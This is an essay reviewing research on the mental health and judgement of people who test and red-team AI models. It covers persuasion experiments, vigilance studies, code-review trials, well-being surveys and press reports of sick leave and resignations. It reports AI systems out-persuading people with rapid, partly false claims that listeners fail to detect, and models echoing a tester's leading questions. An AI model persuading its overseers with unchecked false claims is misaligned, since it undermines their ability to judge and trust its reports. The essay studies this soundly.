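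A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On political attitudes, the AI beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, professional fundraisers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, could each win up to £1,000. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, did not significantly improve their results. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

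The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at their pace, about 55 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words in under a second. Slowing it down cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The people it was persuading were bad at spotting false claims, as the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

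Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This later decline helps little in testing, where a verdict on a model may be due the same week.

The debaters were experts at persuading others, and nobody tested how well they resisted persuasion, so their defeat does not show that expertise fails to protect people. In the closest evidence, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points for those at the 75th percentile of knowledge and 7.0 for those at the 25th. But knowing more than most people about housing policy is very different from being able to read a model's logs.

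Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short warning made people less easily persuaded by a language model. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a model tried to change participants' political views. Some participants first read that language models may have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Views moved by about 8.4 points without this warning, and the warning cut that shift by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant further difference. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and in the second experiment alone, the effect of the general warning fell just short of statistical significance.

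Testers have had a much stronger warning than one paragraph, and have probably caught models lying before. That should help, but none of these experiments checked whether a warning still works in someone's fortieth conversation, after they have grown used to it. In other respects, the experiments may exaggerate the danger. Their models were instructed to persuade, while a model under test may have no such aim. Political questions also have reasonable arguments on both sides, whereas whether an agent deleted a file usually has a factual answer that a colleague who has never spoken to the agent can look up. Testers are more vulnerable to persuasion when the question is about the model's motives, because the model's own account is then part of the evidence.

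Asking testers whether they feel persuaded would not be enough. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. A lab would do better to compare testers' verdicts. Borrowing from the experiment that slowed the AI down, it could also have testers read a model's explanations in short pieces, with time to check each claim. Forcing the model to write less is riskier because it could change the behaviour under test.

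### Watching for rare failures

Laboratory research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for a signal over a long period, goes back to an experiment in which Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock and respond when the hand jumped. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* reports that performance on many vigilance tasks drops substantially within sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the drop typically appears in the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% over half an hour of a monotonous task.

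These are averages. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* points out that researchers do not always find a decline in vigilance, and that a decline can be clear in a group but hard to see in any one person. A manager therefore cannot assume that a particular tester's attention will drop after 20 minutes or hold all morning.

The reviews also describe staying vigilant as hard mental work, and a prolonged watch as stressful. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* lists stress, motivation and the tendency to daydream among the things that affect how far performance falls. A worried tester may therefore miss more, though motivation may offset this in someone who cares about the result. These findings don't show that monitoring makes people ill. The research on cyberattacks also raises doubts about how far findings from dull laboratory tasks apply in an office,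 and reading an agent's log is more interesting than watching a clock.

A recent experiment is closer to the work of supervising agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks and had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two more. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which the checks missed and participants could find only by reading the code closely or running further tests. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

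Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. When they found the defect, they also spent a smaller share of the time typing, perhaps because they were reading. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish successes from failures, so supervisors might not be able to use a wearable monitor to detect when someone has stopped checking properly.

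Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same holds for testers, experience with models does not make up for a lack of subject knowledge.

Success rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. Everyone got the same feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Visible failures had a briefer effect. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are tiny and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the result is relevant to planting bad entries in a log to keep watchers suspicious. A planted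 failure might sharpen attention only until the next clean result, and a supervisor would then have to plant them often.

*Looks Fine to Me* used short, self-paced tasks and did not test monitoring over long periods. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, whereas a tester may read logs for days without finding one. The participants also had less reason to be suspicious than a professional tester, whose job is to find faults. These differences affect detection in opposite directions, so 39% is not an estimate of what a trained tester would catch.

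A team should catch more defects than one person does, but perhaps not many more. If two advanced programmers checked the same code independently, each with a 57% chance of finding the defect, at least one would find it about 82% of the time. This assumes their mistakes are unrelated. In the experiment, nearly all participants missed certain defects, and only 8% succeeded on the hardest task. Two independent reviewers with that success rate would catch the defect about 15% of the time.

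## Interviews and surveys of people who test AI

None of the people in those experiments tested AI for a living. Other researchers have studied people who do, mostly through interviews about how red teams work and occasionally through surveys of how the work makes them feel. The most detailed numbers come from a 2022 Anthropic survey of a small group of its own paid reviewers and a 2023 study of people who handle harmful content for technology companies. Neither study looked specifically at operators of contained, high-capability models, so applying the results to them takes a little extrapolation.

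### Anthropic's well-being survey

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited 324 US crowd workers to produce a large collection of attacks on its language models, so that it could measure how harmful the models were and make them less so. It recruited 307 of the workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something offensive or harmful, usually in one to four exchanges, then rated how well the attack had worked. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, about 80% of them from roughly 50 people.

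The researchers worried that the task might harm the workers, so they read the research on content moderation and interviewed people who had handled worker safety at large technology companies. They then warned workers about what they might see, let them choose their own topics, and told them to stay within their own limits. They also suggested limiting time on the task, taking breaks, going for a walk, and having tea with a friend. Their interviewees had advised paying for time instead of output, because quotas add stress, but the researchers could not do this on Mechanical Turk, where they paid for each set of five conversations.

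A second job was to read 1,000 of the conversations, judge whether the attacks had succeeded and tag the type of harm. Anthropic considered this job potentially riskier because reviewers would read harmful exchanges they had not written. Pendse and colleagues later stressed the opposite danger, of helping to create the material. Anthropic gave the reviewing only to Upwork freelancers whom it knew better, paid them at least $20 an hour, and put them in a shared chat channel with the research staff. Reviewers could also preview a conversation and skip it.

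The published well-being scores come from this reviewing job, not from the attacks. The researchers asked reviewers to rate how strongly the tasks they had just finished made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). They received 49 anonymous responses from a pool of 15 people.

| Negative feeling | Average | Positive feeling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upset | 0.31 | Attentive | 1.73 |
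| Ashamed | 0.24 | Active | 1.33 |
| Nervous | 0.24 | Alert | 1.02 |
| Afraid | 0.24 | Determined | 0.98 |
| Hostile | 0.16 | Inspired | 0.92 |

The reviewers reported very little distress, though their positive feelings were also mild, averaging about 1.2 out of 4. Some said the tasks were fun. Ganguli and colleagues write that the people who carried out the attacks also enjoyed the work and had no significant negative emotions. They base this on surveys and informal feedback and give no scores for that group.

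A low average can include a few very upset responses. An average of 0.31 for "upset" across 49 responses adds up to about 15 points, which could come from 15 slightly upset responses or from three at the top of the scale and three slight ones. The 49 responses also came from far fewer than 49 people. A cheerful reviewer could answer many times, while one who disliked the work could ignore the optional survey or stop reviewing. The researchers sent out the survey by hand, and replies came irregularly.

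Reviewers could skip material, so the scores reflect how they felt after reading what they had agreed to read. They also had a reason to sound cheerful, because the people surveying them also assigned their work. One reviewer commented, "Happy to do more of these". The survey measured feelings right after a task, so it could not detect bad sleep or guilt that appeared weeks later.

The result is believable for the conditions under which Anthropic obtained it. Most people can probably read offensive text for a while without much distress if they can skip the worst of it and stop when they like. A full-time tester with an assigned topic and a release date to meet has much less freedom to do either.

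### The AURA study

A year later, researchers from the University of Minnesota and Microsoft studied people in regular employment in *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024). The paper grouped red teaming with two older jobs, content moderation and data labelling. Content moderators decide whether material posted online breaks the rules, and data labellers sort material into categories, often to train AI models. Zhang also led the workshop proposal on the human factor in red teaming.

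The researchers recruited participants through contacts and referrals between June and August 2023, and technology companies and their contractors passed on the invitation. The researchers received 67 complete responses to an anonymous survey and interviewed 22 people for about an hour each. Nearly all the participants worked full time, as employees or contractors. Only nine survey respondents did any red teaming, four of them exclusively. Seven interviewees did red teaming, one of them exclusively.

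Several people described effects that lasted beyond the working day. Two survey respondents wrote that they had intrusive thoughts and guilt and kept going back over past decisions. Another could no longer watch or listen to stories involving severe violence or crimes against children. One respondent felt less empathy than before, and an interviewee felt both hardened and hypersensitive. A second interviewee warned that growing hardened to the material can impair a worker's judgement.

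Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the distress to moral injury, and think the adversarial side of red teaming adds to it. One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs, learn how people there talk, and bring that language back to the team. The researchers concluded that people who were better at getting harmful output from a model could feel worse about themselves.

Another red-teamer liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it offered the reassurance that "I didn't come up with this". This is a small piece of evidence that writing the prompts is part of the burden, since a tester who uses someone else's prompts still has to read the model's answers.

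But this is only one person's remark, and the researchers did not measure moral injury with a questionnaire. Under Litz's strict definition, much of what these workers describe might be moral distress instead.

The survey ratings are milder than the personal accounts. Respondents rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5 on average, between "fair" and "good". They rated the frequency of nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts at 2.56 out of 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.61. The researchers call these symptoms rare.

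### How troubling accounts and low scores can both be true

Interviews can identify people who were badly affected even when a survey's average conceals them. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around the average, is large here. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, for example, the published figures would fit a group of 100 people in which 74 answered 3 or lower, 12 answered 4, and 14 answered 5 or higher. A researcher who interviewed a few of those 14 would hear about frequent intrusive thoughts, even though the average was low. But the same figures would also fit a group in which nobody answered higher than 5, so on their own they cannot show how many people had frequent symptoms.

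The ratings also left out much of what people talked about. They covered sleep, nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts, but not guilt or hypervigilance, so they could miss a red-teamer who sleeps well but is ashamed of a prompt.

The survey also had a smaller share of red-teamers than the interviews (13% versus 32%), so its average mostly reflects moderators and labellers. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers presumably could not look up their interviewees' scores.

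Red-teamers in the survey also spent less time on harmful content than most of the others, with a median of 15 hours a week, while 61% of all respondents spent 30 to 40 hours. Across the whole sample, people with more exposure tended to sleep worse. The correlation with poor sleep was 0.36 for weekly hours and 0.43 for unbroken hours in a day, so they accounted statistically for about 13% and 18% of the variation in sleep.

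This fits the theory that repeated exposure causes the harm, but long hours at any job can disrupt sleep. Zhang and colleagues report only statistically significant correlations, and they report none between hours of exposure and nightmares or intrusive thoughts, where the theory would most clearly predict one.

If exposure is the cause, the red-teamers of 2023 had some protection because few did the job full time. Some testers now do little else, so the 2023 figures may understate their risk. The red-teamers in the study already saw their workload growing. One said the team was always overbooked, and another said all their colleagues were nervous about keeping up with the volume to come.

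In the last part of the study, 14 content workers attended workshops and voted on whether a list of eleven problems was accurate. Symptoms caused by harmful content were among the six problems they endorsed most strongly. Moral injury was among the three they endorsed least. This counts against the idea that moral injury is common in content work as a whole. It is weaker evidence about red teaming, because only one role represented in the workshops, volunteer AI tester, clearly involved testing models.

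### Interviews about how red teams work

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 red-teamers from various organisations about what makes red teaming less effective. They found that organisations marginalised vulnerable red-teamers, that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release, and that red teams lacked user-centred methods. They trace these problems partly to resistance and inertia inside the organisations, and recommend red teaming throughout a system's development and more research with users.

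These findings are relevant to strain, though they are not symptom counts. A marginalised red-teamer has little control over the work, and in Karasek's demand-control model, low control makes a demanding job harder to bear. A tester who sees a risk that others in the organisation cannot may also feel more responsible for it. Both points are inferences from the theory, not results from the 17 interviews.

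An interviewee in the AURA study said that a team made up only of white men would miss things, so the team needs people from the groups that a model might insult. But those people then have to read repeated offensive statements about their own group, which the interviewee thought could have a long-term effect. If organisations also marginalise these testers, the testers may have the least say over their exposure even though it is the worst.

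Three further studies are about methods. A poster on AI Village's list for DEF CON 34, a hacker conference, also draws on interviews with 17 practitioners about how red teams report their results. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events to examine how people are adapting red teaming to generative AI. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners about why and how they create, reuse and evaluate collections of test prompts.

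With the interviews by Ren and colleagues, that makes 82 interviews on organisation and method, although some people may have taken part in more than one study. In the AURA study, researchers instead asked seven red-teamers directly about their well-being. A tester who doesn't mention insomnia in an interview about test prompts may still have it.

### A survey of people in AI safety and similar fields

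Surveys of the wider AI safety field are indirect evidence about testers, because many people in the field do research, policy or management and never test a restricted model. Spencer Greenberg described one such survey, whose figures circulated in 2026, on the podcast of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The survey's 80 respondents worked on AI safety, other threats to human survival, animal welfare and similar causes.

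The most common complaint was difficulty switching off from work (68%). About six in ten reported burnout, and a similar share felt like impostors. Respondents also reported guilt (56%), anxiety or worry (54%), and hopelessness or depression (29%). Just over half said such problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Most of those who struggled were still functioning but found it hard to rest or keep up their motivation.

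One sceptic suspected that long hours, competition for status and weak boundaries between work and home explain much of the distress in both AI safety and academia. The sceptic argued that young academics report similar problems without working on catastrophic risks. In a survey of postdoctoral researchers by the journal Nature, for instance, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. People in AI safety might prefer to blame their distress on thinking about catastrophe for a living because that explanation is more flattering to them.

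The reply was that academia is notorious for bad pay and insecure jobs, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in a better-funded field are just as unhappy, something about the subject may be adding to the strain. But better funding does not guarantee secure jobs. One estimate put full-time staff at dedicated AI safety organisations at about 1,100 in 2025, while organisers of training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because fellows come and go during the year, but they suggest that many people in the field are between short contracts.

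The comparison cannot settle the argument because the surveys asked different people different questions. One counted people who had considered leaving or cutting back for any reason, while the other counted only those who had considered leaving over mental health. The sceptic had also used a chatbot to find the academic figures.

If insecure work is the main cause of testers' distress, a permanent contract may help them more than a therapist who specialises in fears about AI. Salaried testers should then be less distressed than contract workers who do the same tests. If the subject itself is the cause, testers should be more distressed than engineers with similar contracts and hours at the same company. The survey of 80 people cannot be used to test either prediction because it mixed AI safety with other causes.

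### Why there is no prevalence rate

To calculate a prevalence rate, the share of testers who have a particular condition at a given time, a researcher would have to decide who counts as a tester and what counts as a case, then question every tester or a random sample. Anthropic surveyed its own freelancers, and the AURA researchers relied largely on contacts and referrals. Neither team used a random sample or diagnosed anyone.

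Even a random sample would often be too small to catch an uncommon problem. If 5% of red-teamers had a serious condition, the chance that none of 17 randomly chosen interviewees had it would be 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%. A researcher who found no cases could therefore wrongly conclude that the condition does not occur.

With only nine red-teamers, as in the AURA survey, the chance of missing the condition rises to 63%. A researcher would need 59 people for a 95% chance of including at least one who has it. If none of 17 randomly chosen people had the condition, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 16%.

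Relying on volunteers creates a different error, which a larger sample does not fix. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 testers, or 5%, have the condition, and that 10% of the healthy testers, or 190 people, answer a survey. If those with the condition are twice as likely to answer, because they want someone to hear about it, 20 of them reply and the measured rate is 9.5%. If they are half as likely to answer, because they are exhausted or ashamed, only 5 reply and the measured rate is 2.6%. The researcher cannot tell from the replies which error has occurred.

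Interviews and surveys can easily miss people who have left the job. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may over-represent workers who stayed, and they call for research with those who quit. Anthropic's survey had a similar weakness on a smaller scale, because reviewers received it only after completing a batch of tasks.

Confidentiality limits who can speak and what they can talk about. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* notes that companies often red team in proprietary or confidential settings, which outside researchers can rarely observe. Partly for this reason, the study used interviews rather than fieldwork. The interviewers based their questions on data sets and articles that participants had already published, to make idealised accounts of the work less likely. That choice also favoured people who were free to publish, which operators of restricted models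 often are not.

The AURA researchers did not ask people to name their employers, which presumably made it easier for them to speak freely. But without that information, nobody can tell whether the nine red-teamers in the survey came from nine teams or one. If they all had the same manager, a single bad workplace could have shaped all nine answers.

Finally, a rate is hard to interpret without a comparison group. If a fifth of a company's testers slept badly, testing might not be the cause, because a fifth of its other engineers might sleep badly too. Anthropic did not compare its reviewers with freelancers who read harmless conversations. The AURA researchers could compare people with more and less exposure, but their survey had no group of people at the same companies who never handled harmful content.

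A researcher would need roughly 460 randomly chosen testers to estimate a 5% rate to within two percentage points, which is several times the number of technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. It would be more practical for an outside body to survey every tester at several companies and institutes, along with colleagues who do not test models, and to keep following the people who leave. Gillespie and colleagues want computer scientists and social scientists to study red teaming together. Zhang and colleagues have asked organisations for long-term studies, and want researchers to track moral injury in people who generate harmful material and compare them with people who only view it.

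## Case reports from laboratories and institutes

Until someone runs such studies, much of what the public hears about testers' health comes from journalists and from people in the industry writing about themselves. News coverage tends to group together people worn out by deadlines, people afraid of what AI will do to society, people sickened by what a model wrote, and people who came to see a model as a companion or a conscious being. A shorter working week might help only the first group. Many of the people in these stories build AI rather than test it.

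### Sick leave at the AI Security Institute

The case closest to the work of operators appeared in the Financial Times on 22 September 2026, under the headline "AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society". An account of the article by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*, reports that several staff at Britain's AI Security Institute were on sick leave with stress and receiving counselling. The newspaper's sources attributed the stress to tight schedules for pre-release model testing and to worry about how fast AI was spreading and improving. They also described low morale and burnout.

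이 (2026) reports in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*, an article in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, that the Financial Times had four sources for this. In this article, staff had taken leave or seen a counsellor, whereas the broadcaster reported that they had done both. The difference matters a little because someone who sees a counsellor and keeps working is probably less ill than someone who can't work, and may simply be making good use of help that the institute offers.

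All the health claims come from unnamed people. Neither SBS nor the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* includes a reply from the institute, though it may have given one. The claim about workload has some support on the record. In a statement carried by LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* two weeks before the Financial Times article, the Cabinet Office said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra just the previous week, ahead of its public release. The accounts do not give the jobs of the people on leave. Some of these people presumably test models, since the sources blamed the testing schedule, but others could be managers or support staff.

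The fear seems to be strongest among those who understand the results best. A former researcher at the institute told the Financial Times that recent progress had shaken specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry in particular. Models had begun to find flaws in code that people had missed and, as the Ukrainian news site Babel also reports, to create viruses with no counterpart in nature. The former researcher said colleagues kept asking whether anything could stop this. A recipe that looks like dull chemistry to a software engineer may frighten a biologist who can see that it would work. Hiring more experts would improve the tests, but the results might trouble those experts most.

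Testers at the institute have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. A red-teamer there may therefore never have seen a model pass.

It would be a mistake for a counsellor to treat an employee's fear as a symptom or an exaggeration, because the institute that employs them officially holds a similar view. In a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham read from in November, the institute said that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain. It also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. Counselling could still help the employee sleep, or stop thinking about work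 at the weekend, without settling whether the fear is justified.

Management may also be to blame. Kommersant quotes a former employee of the institute who thought that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can create a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. A manager can then justify almost any deadline, and an employee who asks for a day off may feel that they are letting humanity down. If this is the main cause, better managers would reduce the sick leave even if the models grew more dangerous. But the former employee was explaining how such a culture can arise, which does not show that it made any particular person ill.

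Absence can also increase the workload for the remaining staff. Kommersant argues that losing experienced staff reduces the capacity for independent testing. If one member of a team of four goes on leave and the deadline doesn't change, the other three each have a third more work. One person's illness, even if unrelated to AI, could therefore lead to several people being off sick because of the extra work.

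### Complaints at the companies

The Financial Times also found people with similar worries at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One DeepMind employee said that making AI safer felt like an impossible task. The employee mentioned a dispute in April, when Google staff objected to the US Defense Department using the company's AI for classified military work, and described people leaving or taking sick leave for their mental health. The employee thought this was partly because people felt they were losing control and partly because they felt they were building something harmful.

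These worries are mostly about what customers will do with AI, while testers usually worry about what the model can do. A Google engineer might find the model itself well behaved and still be distressed by a military contract. Having a say in which contracts the company accepts might help that engineer, but better tests would not. The DeepMind employee's reference to "many" colleagues is one person's impression of a large company.

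Hieu Pham, by contrast, wrote about his own health under his own name. He left OpenAI in early 2026 after a little over seven months on its technical staff, having worked at xAI and Google DeepMind before that. "I am burnt out," he wrote on X (Hindustan Times, *‘I am burnt out’*). He called the decline in his mental health "real, miserable, scary, and dangerous" and said he would take his family to Vietnam and look for a cure.

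Pham's story changed in the retelling. In the SBS account, he says that building something extremely intelligent comes at a price, which makes AI itself sound like the cause. In his English post, he wrote that "the intensive work" came with a price and was proud of the intelligent systems he had helped to create, so his complaint was about overwork. The words of the unnamed people in the Financial Times article were also translated into Korean or Russian, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on their exact wording.

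Pham had posted earlier that he finally felt "the existential threat" of AI, and asked what would be left for humans to do once AI became too good. His farewell post does not mention that worry, so the posts do not establish that fear of AI made him ill, though it may have worn him down as well. A reader could easily conclude that it did from NDTV's *OpenAI Employee Quits Due To "Scary" And "Dangerous" Mental Health Toll*, which puts the two posts side by side. Neither news report describes him as a tester.

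### Resignations over risk and values

The SBS article that reports the sick leave also mentions two departures, although neither person is known to have been ill. Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team at Anthropic, announced his departure in February 2026, the same week an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). In a public letter quoted in The New Indian Express, Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He added that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions", and that he planned to explore a degree in poetry.

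Sharma's letter describes a gap between values and conduct, which could be read as moral injury, but he reports no guilt, shame or other symptoms. Leaving a job that no longer fits your values can also be a healthy response to such a gap. The letter is good evidence of what Sharma thought about the world and his employer, but it contains almost no evidence about his health.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself. Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem all-powerful (Fortune, 2026). Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". That motive is more plausible for a company about to sell shares than for someone who has just left it and called it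 irresponsible.

A few days later, Coxon told the BBC that his former colleagues were frightened too. Some were quietly making back-up plans and thinking of buying property in the countryside, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). This account is second-hand, from someone who had just resigned in protest and whose friends at work may have been more worried than most. Still, at least two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with his warning. One Anthropic safety researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Although his view of the danger was much the same as Coxon's, he had not resigned, and he thought the company was trying its best.

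Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, reportedly dismissed Coxon's warnings outright. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Both were disputing the risk. Even if they are right about that, Coxon could still be right about his colleagues, because testers can lose sleep over a disaster that never happens.

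Two safety researchers at Google DeepMind, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, also announced in September that they had left because of the risks of AI. Engels said he had enjoyed his work there, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’*, and he moved to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. If fear of AI commonly leads people to testing, as it did Engels, testers could be more anxious than other engineers even if the work did them no harm. An employer would have to measure testers' anxiety on their first day and again later to tell whether the work had contributed to it.

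The Financial Times counted more than 12 senior researchers who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind in two years after expressing concern about safety. That figure is sometimes a good measure of disagreement inside the companies but a poor measure of illness. Such a count would include Engels and might exclude Pham, who said he was ill.

### Disturbing content

In 2024, Evan Selinger, a philosopher, and Brenda Leong, a lawyer who works on AI, published a first-person account of red teaming in the Boston Globe. It addresses how a model's words can upset testers, which none of the earlier cases involves. Both gave their names, which strengthens the account as evidence because a sceptical reader could ask them what they did and for how long.

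An essay like this cannot show which part of the work causes the distress. Red-teamers often invent, read and grade the material in a single sitting, so they may blame the wrong part. People who find red teaming easy also have little reason to write to a newspaper about it, so opinion pages are likely to leave out people like Anthropic's freelance reviewers, some of whom called their tasks fun.

The accounts in the Financial Times article do not mention disturbing content, although staff at the AI Security Institute spend part of their time getting models to produce harmful answers. One possible reason is that much of this material is dangerous without being revolting. Step-by-step instructions for breaking into a network, for example, contain no cruelty and no victims. Blurring images or letting staff skip the worst text might help someone who tests for racist abuse, but it would do little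 for a colleague who is frightened because the instructions are correct. The sources may also have found it easier to talk to a reporter about deadlines than about being disturbed by their work.

### Attachment and changed beliefs

The best-known tester to change his mind about a model is Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google. In 2021 he began talking to the company's chatbot LaMDA to check whether it would produce discriminatory or hateful language. He concluded that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own, and said so in the Washington Post in June 2022. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him the following month. The company said its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his claims and that the evidence did not support them.

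Lemoine gave interviews and published an edited transcript of his conversations, so this case does not depend on unnamed sources, as the sick leave in London does. The cause of his belief is harder to establish. He said that his opinion about LaMDA rested on his religious beliefs, which he had held long before he used a chatbot. In the transcript, he tells LaMDA that he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. Language models tend to agree with the assumption in such a question, so he may have brought the belief to the conversation and had it repeated back to him.

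Lemoine did not present himself as unwell, so a wellbeing survey would probably have missed the change in his beliefs. An outsider reading his transcripts could have noticed that he was leading LaMDA. Google's reviewers were not ideal for this because their employer had an obvious interest in what they concluded.

In 2024, OpenAI reported something milder in the GPT-4o system card, a safety document. During early testing, which included red teaming and trials by its own staff, some people used language that might indicate a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company thought these cases looked harmless but wanted to know what would happen over longer periods.

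The passage does not identify the speaker as a red-teamer, give a count, or show whether anyone's judgement suffered. The sentence could be a sincere goodbye, a joke at the end of a contract, or a test, since a red-teamer checking whether a model encourages dependence has to say something affectionate to it. OpenAI could have found out by asking the person.

Before he left Anthropic, Sharma led a more recent study of 1.5 million conversations between ordinary users and the company's chatbot, Claude. It looked for answers that might distort a user's view of reality or reinforce harmful beliefs. Severe risks appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users often approved more strongly of the riskier conversations. The study did not examine testers, but if they react the same way, a second person may need to review any conversation that a tester reports as unusually good.

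Both cases of attachment involve obsolete models. Current models are more fluent, which could make attachment more likely, but testers have also had years to get used to fluent machines. An absence of public cases would not show that testers had stopped believing models are conscious, because a tester who came to believe this in 2026 would know what happened to Lemoine and might say nothing.

Testers can also be right to change their beliefs. The institute's biologists and hackers apparently became more frightened because of what they saw models do, and tests are meant to change people's minds in that way. A colleague could, at least in principle, check their conclusions by running the same test. Lemoine had run no experiment showing that LaMDA had feelings, so his colleagues had none to repeat. A supervisor who is unsure whether a tester has learned something or grown fond of the model could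 start by asking what result would change the tester's mind.

### How often, and why

One good case is enough to show that something can happen. Lemoine's case shows that a professional tester can come to believe that a chatbot has feelings, and Pham's shows that a successful engineer at a leading AI company can burn out. The evidence for stress-related sick leave at the AI Security Institute is a little weaker, because it depends on four people whose reliability only the Financial Times can assess. The Korean, Russian and Ukrainian articles all repeat the same report, so they add no independent confirmation.

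These reports don't show how common the problems are. "Several" people on leave at an institute of roughly 100 may not be unusual, depending on the exact number. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of staff in ordinary offices take leave for stress in a given year. An institute of 100 with no special problem would then have three or more cases in about 58% of years, and five or more in about 18%. Three cases would be unremarkable, while five would be a reason to look more closely. Even five would be weak evidence, because reporters choose to write about institutes where people are ill.

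Case reports are even weaker evidence of why people became ill. The sources at the institute blamed both the testing schedule and the pace of AI progress, but these are hard to separate because a new model brings a deadline and a frightening new capability in the same week. Staff who become ill after a launch could be reacting to either, and may not know which.

The interruption in access to new American models in September offered a rare chance to separate the effects of workload and fear. For 17 days, the institute's testers presumably had fewer launches to prepare for but just as much reason to fear the models. If they slept better during that time, it would suggest that workload had been disturbing their sleep, while no improvement would suggest fear. The comparison would be rough, because 17 days is short and losing access was itself a worry. The institute could still look at its sickness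 and counselling records for those weeks, as long as it grouped them so that nobody could identify an individual.

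## Evidence from comparable jobs

Because nobody has measured how many AI testers are unwell, people who write about them often use figures from other jobs. Content moderators spend hours a day on disturbing material, police analysts look at images of child abuse, and soldiers and slaughterhouse workers kill as part of their work. Each job resembles AI testing in some way, but the differences may matter more. Moderators are the closest match, but *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) reports that only a few recent studies have tried to measure or improve their well-being, and that researchers disagree about what to measure.

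### Surveys of content moderators

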